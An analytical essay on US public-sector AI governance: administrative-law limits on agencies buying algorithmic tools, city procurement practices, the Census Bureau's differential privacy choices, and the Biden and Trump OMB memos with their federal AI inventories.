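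The closest precedent is *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974). The board had adopted a table that combined six grades of offence with four bands of a "salient factor score" to give a range of months in prison, and called it a general statement of policy. The appeals court held that the public should have had a chance to comment, because the score was computed mechanically and the table had a substantial effect on prisoners. In a later case, a regulation required "appropriate" fences for dangerous animals, and an Agriculture Department memo set the minimum height at eight feet. Judge Richard Posner ruled that this also required public comment, because eight feet cannot be derived from the word "appropriate". A risk threshold in software the government buys often can't be derived from the legal text either.

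These precedents concern public participation, but courts also strike down federal decisions as "arbitrary and capricious" when an agency has not examined the relevant facts and connected them to its choice. They have applied this standard to several elements of machine learning that went by older names. In 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., told a mine-safety agency to reconsider its decision on carbon monoxide monitors because the agency had analysed false negatives but ignored false positives. In 2007 the same court faulted a road-safety agency for not disclosing the method behind its model of driver fatigue.

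Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that an agency's decision is arbitrary and capricious if it installs a vendor's system without knowing its target, data or thresholds, because the agency cannot give reasons for the decision. They add that explaining the model would not be enough, because an agency can describe exactly how a system scores people without having a justification for scoring them that way.

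The argument is stronger against federal agencies than against most of the buyers in its examples. The Administrative Procedure Act does not bind state courts or city police, so Loomis could not have relied on it. Many states have similar standards, but lawyers would have to make the case state by state. It is also unclear whether a score constrains an official. The Parole Board's table set a range of months, while COMPAS formally leaves the decision to the judge, and Christin found that some probation officers adjust its inputs. Mulligan and Bamberger answer that staff may come to defer to machines over time, which is plausible, but a court would want evidence about the particular office.

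The regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are less worried. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), they imagine fully automated antitrust review and securities rules that adjust in real time, and conclude that responsible use of machine learning can fit within existing administrative law. Officials would still choose the algorithm's objective. In a 2019 article on transparency, they argue that an agency can give adequate reasons by disclosing that objective and showing that the algorithm meets it, without explaining how it reached each output.

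They have in mind an agency that knows what it asked for, and Wisconsin apparently did not. The deeper disagreement is over whether accuracy is a sufficient reason for an agency's choice of model. If the Postal Service uses software to read handwritten addresses, it can show that more letters arrive, and few people will care which model it chose. But a tool that predicts re-arrest very accurately may still be predicting the wrong thing. Validation doesn't test whether re-arrest is the right thing to predict, so Mulligan and Bamberger have the better argument for tools of that kind.

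### What agencies could do instead

Officials cannot justify choices they do not understand, so Mulligan and Bamberger want shared teams of experts modeled on the US Digital Service and 18F. The US Digital Service brought engineers and designers into government for limited terms, and 18F built software with agencies and wrote guides for them. The Obama administration created both, and neither survived 2025 in that form.

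The experts would help agencies write impact assessments, which set out a system's design choices and their likely effects. Federal agencies already have to write them for privacy, with uneven results. In earlier research, Mulligan and Bamberger found that under the same legal requirement, the Department of Homeland Security handled radio-frequency identification chips responsibly, while the State Department failed to discuss the risks or the alternatives. Mulligan and Bamberger concluded that assessments work only when expert staff conduct them. They also want agencies to publish the results.

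The national network that allocates organs for transplant is a working example of public engagement. It relies on specialist committees and publishes the factors and weights in its formulas. New York City instead set up one task force to study automated decisions across the city government. In April 2019, two task force members testified that the city had not identified a single system for them. Mulligan and Bamberger suspect that agencies find such a wide-ranging body more threatening than one that works within a single field and includes that field's experts.

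They also want contestable design, so that staff can question and adjust a system after the purchase. They want Rekognition's threshold to be easy for staff to change, which is in tension with their call for agencies to settle thresholds through reasoned and public deliberation. If a police department holds hearings and chooses 99%, a detective should not be able to move it to 80% because a case has gone cold. The department could let staff adjust the setting within published limits and log every change, but then it would need to deliberate about the limits.

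### The Census Bureau asks the public about noise

The 2020 census was a hard test of public participation, because the technical choice was difficult even for specialists. The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that any individual's answers are harder to work out. Under this standard, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but noisier figures.

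In the textbook method for a single count, the average size of the error is 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the count is off by 2 on average. An error of 2 is negligible in a city of 100,000, but it can make a block of 10 people appear to have 8 or 12. Setting ε therefore means deciding how much accuracy to give up for privacy, and small communities lose the most accuracy relative to their size.

The Bureau ran old census records through versions of the new system and published the results as demonstration data. A county official could look up her own county and see how the noise changed its figures without understanding the mathematics. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, praise the demonstration data for letting people explore how different choices would affect their own interests. Users' feedback also seems to have influenced the Bureau's final choice of ε.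 The demonstration data of April 2021 used a total ε of 12.2, spread over many tables, and in June the Bureau settled on 19.61, which made the figures more accurate.

They draw on a more guarded 2024 study of the episode by Amina Abdu, Lauren Chambers, Mulligan and Abigail Jacobs, who concluded that such materials cannot connect distant communities unless trusted experts help people use them, and that participation must address policy decisions as well as technical ones. Users could argue about how much noise to add, but the Bureau had already decided on differential privacy. The Bureau also controlled the system and could publish what it liked, whereas a city that leases a product may need the vendor's permission even to test it.

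### How cities actually acquire AI

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers checked them against any purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates they could get. They found the cities through professional contacts. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents, so the results are a poor guide to small towns.

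Much of what they heard supports Mulligan and Bamberger. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. In one, evaluators scored bidders from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. Cities had to sign contracts before they could access systems behind vendors' paywalls, and several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. When one city bought a chatbot, the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

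But many AI tools never go through a formal purchase. Employees can buy cheap products with a government card, and free tools, donations and contracts borrowed from other governments may also skip the usual steps. A procurement director explained that price limits are meant to sort projects by risk, using dollar value as a proxy. That may work for road repairs, but it works badly for AI, since one city's generative AI pilot cost $5 and a free transcription tool can expose residents' information. A policymaking process that starts when the city invites bids would miss both tools.

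Three of the cities had set up separate AI reviews, which can also cover free tools. One ran its review inside the online purchasing system it had used for years, so an analyst there was fairly confident that the review would catch new AI tools. Mulligan and Bamberger contrast a "procurement mindset" with a "policymaking" one, but this city used its procurement system to raise the policy questions.

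### One AI regulator or many?

Instead of lending experts to existing agencies, Congress could gather them in a new agency with power over AI in general. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed one that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, wanted a cabinet-level organisation. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a new agency was necessary, but found little support. In January 2024 Senators Michael Bennet, Elizabeth Warren, Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch called for a new regulator of digital markets, including AI. They warned that very rich companies would exploit the gaps if Congress divided oversight among agencies.

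Mulligan and Bamberger think a single AI regulator would be a mistake. Aeroplanes created a new industry for the Federal Aviation Administration to oversee, whereas AI is a component of products in many existing industries. Companies could also easily capture a specialised agency and bend it to their own interests. It would face a few firms with enormous resources and similar aims, and they would not have to compete with other industries for its attention.

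Mulligan and Bamberger's most important objection to a new agency is that it would displace expertise about the fields where people use AI. Suppose a bank and a hospital both use the same language model. A lending regulator will ask whether rejected applicants get reasons, and a health regulator will ask for evidence about patients. An agency that tests the model alone could approve it without learning much about either issue, and the bank might then cite the approval to avoid stricter lending rules. They prefer field-centric governance, which leaves authority with each field's agencies and gives them shared technical help. They borrow the phrase "normal technology" from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and use it to mean that people can shape AI towards different ends, and that regulators should not treat it as uniquely ungovernable.

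Mulligan and Bamberger take a similar position on whether regulation should focus on risks or rights. Risk-based rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, concentrate on the most dangerous uses and leave firms some freedom in how they comply, but many harms are hard to measure, and firms may reduce compliance to paperwork. Rights-based rules, such as the EU's data protection law, guarantee everyone a minimum of protection whatever the level of risk, but rights can conflict, and once engineers build a particular balance between them into a product, that balance is hard to change. Mulligan and Bamberger would use the law of each field to decide which rights matter and how much risk to them is tolerable, then use risk assessment to protect them. This is sensible for a loan or a diagnosis, where such law exists.

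Some dangers arise before anyone uses a model in a particular field. Suppose a company trains a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and thieves copy it from the company's servers before release. Lending and health regulators would have nothing to inspect, because no bank or hospital would be using the model yet. Altman's proposed licence would have applied at this stage, as would the legislation that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" in November 2026. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also proposes that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

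Calling AI normal does not answer this. Biology is a normal science, yet American laboratories must register with the government before they handle the most dangerous pathogens, and the Food and Drug Administration separately regulates the vaccines that may result. Congress could divide AI regulation the same way, with a narrow authority overseeing frontier training and existing agencies overseeing use. Mulligan and Bamberger note that the Biden administration required several companies to report on powerful models, under rules based on computing power rather than use, but they leave those reports out of their field-centric account.

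A narrow authority need not displace anyone's field expertise, but it would make the problem of capture worse. It would oversee only a handful of companies, and Amodei, the head of one of them, has proposed the rules. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". This risk is a reason to give the new authority technical staff who do not depend on the labs, and to make it publish its reasons for letting a training run go ahead. It is not a decisive reason to leave frontier training to field agencies, because banks and drug companies lobby those agencies too.

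## What did federal AI policy do in her White House years, and what is left of it?

In 2023 Mulligan took leave from Berkeley to join the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as deputy US chief technology officer for policy. According to FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy*, the job also made her a principal adviser to the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal AI research and policy. She succeeded Lynne Parker, who had left the year before. By March 2024 she was principal deputy chief technology officer, and she also served as director of the initiative office. She served in 2023–2024, according to her own article.

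There is little public record of what Mulligan personally did at the White House. When she took the job, she said she wanted to advance the privacy and equity priorities of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper OSTP had published in October 2022, before she arrived. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Mulligan and Bamberger later presented the administration's record as a model of AI governance, but said in a footnote that they were not claiming their research had driven it. Mulligan had served in that administration, so her praise needs checking against other accounts.

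Her testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights, which was examining how federal agencies use facial recognition, is better documented. In March 2024 she told the commission that draft guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) "would establish a rigorous set of risk management processes and requirements" for AI that affects people's rights. Nextgov/FCW's *Civil Rights commission digs into government use of facial recognition* also reports that Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that seven law enforcement agencies had used the technology without first requiring staff training. That September, the commission's *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) found no federal law or regulation that expressly authorised or limited federal use of facial recognition. Much therefore depended on the guidance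 she had described, which a later president could rewrite.

### The order and the memo

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It encouraged existing agencies to use their powers against the risks of AI in their own fields, an approach Mulligan and Bamberger call field-centric governance. They point to a 2024 rule requiring hospitals and health insurers to take reasonable steps to find and reduce discrimination by their decision tools. The order also started a hiring drive and an inquiry into open AI models, and required OMB to write binding guidance on the government's own use of AI.

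OMB published a draft two days later, so its staff had clearly begun before the order. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace much of the text to the Blueprint and find some sentences in both documents. Sorelle Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, so she knows the history firsthand but also has a stake in it. The memo had other sources too. Congress had demanded such guidance in 2020 and 2022, and an order from the first Trump administration already required agencies to list their uses of AI.

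OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the final guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), on March 28, 2024. Its strictest requirements applied to AI that served as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess each use case, meaning each use of AI in a particular task and institution. If an agency used one language model both to draft press releases and to help decide benefit claims, only the second use would need the stricter safeguards. The guidance also covered simple software. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, uses logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, to sort patients by risk.

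Mulligan and Bamberger consider this focus on use cases an underappreciated change. Testing a model in isolation can miss what happens when a hurried official relies on it, or when applicants cannot correct their records.

### One refusal under the 2024 memo

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit. Software estimates from her medical records whether she qualifies, and an official relies on the estimate to refuse her.

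Before using the software, the agency should have written an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, expected benefit and data quality, and the reasons for choosing AI over other methods. It should have tested the software in realistic conditions and consulted people it would affect. It also had to look for disparities between groups. For example, the software might underrate applicants who speak little English because their doctors write shorter notes. The agency would have had to reduce that disparity, or stop using the software if it could not. Anyone could have learned that the software existed from a plain-language entry in a public inventory.

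After the refusal, the agency had to notify the woman that AI had contributed to it. The notice should have included an explanation and information about any right to appeal. She could then have asked a person to reconsider and pointed out, for example, that the software never received the records from her second hospital. She could also have chosen a human decision from the start, where feasible.

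These steps mostly protect contestability in the legal sense, a person's right to challenge a decision about them. The memo required training for officials who used the software, but it did not require software that they could question and adjust as they worked.

The safeguards also had exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer, a post the memo created, could waive requirements, and several applied only "where practicable" or "where appropriate". Privacy was not a focus either, even though a privacy scholar then held a senior White House post. Friedler and Selbst report that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already did everything necessary, which made new privacy rules hard to justify internally.

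Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. Donald Trump returned to office fifty days later.

### New staff and open models

By the end of July 2024, the hiring drive had brought in over 200 people, nearly 50 of them at the Department of Homeland Security. The government's personnel office listed "values-driven design" among the technical skills agencies should look for, alongside more common ones such as machine learning. The term meant building protections for rights, safety, privacy and equity into a system, and telling users about the important value choices in it. This is very close to Mulligan's research, though she doesn't claim credit for it in her article.

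The hiring drive was small compared with the government's needs. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that just under 3% of more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016 mentioned AI, though the share reached about 8% in 2024. Officials had planned another 500 hires between September 2024 and September 2025.

The order told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to study powerful open models, whose developers publish their weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can retrain the model and remove its safety limits. The agency invited written comments and held public meetings. Much of the earlier debate had been about weapons and cyberattacks, but the agency also considered competition, scientific research and human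 rights. In July 2024 it recommended against restrictions for the time being. It had too little evidence about the added risk of publishing weights to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It proposed that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

Mulligan and Bamberger praise the inquiry as a public discussion of whether government should shape a technology at all, a kind of discussion they had previously found had no clear venue. They also see the recommendation as an example of restraint that keeps later choices open. The first point is persuasive, but the second is only half right, because the government can still restrict future models but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Waiting for evidence may still have been sensible, since a ban would have hurt researchers and small firms.

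### What the Trump administration kept

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered OMB to revise the memo. On April 3 OMB replaced it with M-25-21. The new memo is shorter, at about 9,700 words compared with 14,700, but it kept more of the safeguards than one might expect after the revocation.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
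| Uses covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One "high-impact" category, mostly the same uses; elections and many education uses no longer presumed to count |
| Public inventory | Required | Kept |
| Impact assessment | Required, including why AI suits the task better than alternatives | Kept, in less detail |
| Testing, monitoring and staff training | Required | Kept |
| Public consultation | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |
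| Disparities between groups | Reduce harmful ones, even if lawful | Look for effects that may break civil rights law |
| Notice to a person refused, with an explanation | Included | Dropped |
| Human review on appeal | Included | Kept |
| Option to have a human decide instead | Where practicable | Dropped |
| Use that fails the requirements | Must stop | Must stop |

Friedler and Selbst find the continuity more striking than the changes. They think any large government needs a document that turns general principles into instructions, and they note that acts of Congress still required this one. Some of the people were the same too, including Lynne Parker, Mulligan's predecessor, who returned to OSTP as its principal deputy director.

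Though the cuts are few, they matter to the woman refused a benefit. She can still appeal, but the memo no longer requires anyone to tell her that AI helped to refuse her, so she may spend the appeal arguing about her health when the problem is a missing hospital file. The disparity affecting applicants with little English may also go uncorrected. In another order, Trump declared that disparate impact, the legal theory used to challenge neutral rules that fall harder on one group, "violates our Constitution". Friedler and Selbst say this misstates current law, but an agency that follows the president's view has little reason to look for such effects.

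OMB also replaced its guidance on buying AI. The Biden version, M-24-18, aimed to get agencies enough information from vendors, and enough access to their systems, to judge the effects on rights and safety. Its successor, M-25-22, still requires contracts for high-impact uses to ensure compliance with the minimum safeguards. The Trump administration has used purchasing to promote its own values, with an order that threatens to exclude models with built-in "ideological biases or social agendas". This supports Mulligan and Bamberger's claim that procurement makes policy. Brookings recommends applying the order evenly, so that it doesn't just shift any bias from one side to the other.

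The 2025 memos were still the governing guidance when Brookings published its review in April 2026. By then, the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test advanced models, had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a narrower agenda.

### Do mandates help agencies that lack staff?

Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, objected to this approach while the Biden memo was still in force. She thinks sensible safeguards turn into obstacles as they pass down through layers of cautious officials, a process she calls the "cascade of rigidity".

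Her main example is a federal security law that gives software teams a list of about 300 controls. Teams are supposed to choose the ones that fit their project, but she writes that they routinely have to implement all 300, because several layers of managers must approve the launch and none wants to be blamed for a missing control. The work can add months or years and leaves less time for testing, so the software ends up less secure.

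Pahlka expected the same to happen to AI safeguards. If agencies treated consultation as formal rulemaking, it would take four years on average, and the technology would be long out of date by then. Equity studies could stall because privacy and paperwork laws restrict the data agencies collect. Of the 25 agencies that planned such studies under an earlier order, 21 reported serious data problems. After hearing that AI was risky, one health official tried to stop certain programmes from using "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematical analysis.

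She accepts that government AI needs constraints. But she thinks agencies have too many people who check work and too few who can do it, and that chief AI officers may become one more layer of approval. She would start by asking what prevents an agency from delivering, then remove some of those obstacles, for example by giving the agency more freedom over how it spends its money.

Her weakest example is the Postal Service, which has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. She asks whether people would now have a right to opt out. Read sensibly, the final memo's strict safeguards would not cover an envelope reader, because it makes no significant decision about anyone's rights. She would reply that a nervous official might apply them anyway, and the story about algorithms makes that believable.

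Canada has tried to make the burden proportionate to the risk. Its agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and their duties increase with the score. Software that reads envelopes would presumably score low. But Friedler and Selbst point out that an agency can offset one kind of risk against another to reach a lower tier. The OMB memos instead require minimum practices for every high-impact use unless an official waives them.

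Mulligan's likely answer to Pahlka has to be inferred from her other work. She would probably agree about capacity and point to the hiring drive. She and Bamberger had found that privacy assessments work only when expert staff conduct them. But she would add that an agency with no duty to examine its software may leave the policy choices to the vendor, as Wisconsin apparently did with COMPAS. Good engineers can do little about that if their managers have a deadline and no obligation to listen to them.

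### What the inventories show

Federal agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, which suggests that the safeguards did little to stop agencies from adopting AI. However, some of the growth reflects clearer reporting instructions, and nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not been deployed. The inventories also leave out projects that officials abandoned before proposing them.

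In the 2025 inventories, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing their risks. A blank entry doesn't prove that nobody tested the system. Agencies also still had time to document their safeguards. The new memo gave them 365 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, and that deadline fell in April 2026, after the inventories. But the systems were already affecting people, and the Biden memo's deadline for testing and impact assessments had passed in December 2024.

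Agencies also decide for themselves which AI uses count as high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses from 2024 to 2025 and found that 85% of those flagged in 2024 kept a high-impact label in 2025. The label was dropped for 32 uses, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. One group of downgraded tools helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Brookings treats this test as new in 2025, but Friedler and Selbst quote nearly the same words from the 2024 memo, so some agencies may have started to read them more narrowly. The reading matters because the order in which a tool shows warnings to an agent can affect the outcome even if the agent makes every decision.

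The inventories leave out the Defense Department and any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. A complete entry also does not guarantee good safeguards. GAO found that OMB's government-wide guidance still did not fully address privacy risks, a gap the Biden memo also had.

So far, agencies have adopted AI quickly and left the safeguards undocumented, whereas Pahlka predicted that the safeguards would stop them from adopting it. Her explanation may still be right, because an agency without enough technical staff will struggle to test a system or describe its tests. The inventories can't show whether the safeguards are undocumented for that reason or because agencies weren't interested in them.

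Staffing got worse in 2025. The government closed 18F and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. Nearly every member of the Defense Digital Service, a similar team at the Pentagon, resigned that April, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026). Many of the people hired in the Biden recruitment drive were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss, but Brookings could not establish how many left. The Trump administration has since announced the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for two years.

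Mulligan and Bamberger worry that people will now want technologists out of government. They write of "rogue technologists" who disregard the law and use technology to destroy public institutions, but say that excluding technologists would be a mistake. They argue that government cannot deliver services or enforce the law without people who understand its computers, and that the lawyers "currently shredding the government" far outnumber the technologists.

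They are right that government needs such people, but hiring them does not settle how to restrain officials who ignore the rules. The 2024 skills list described technologists who protect rights, and the next administration was free to recruit for other skills. The Civil Rights Commission had recommended that Congress give people harmed by the misuse of facial recognition a way to seek legal redress. With such a law, an injured person would not have to rely on the current administration to enforce its own memo.
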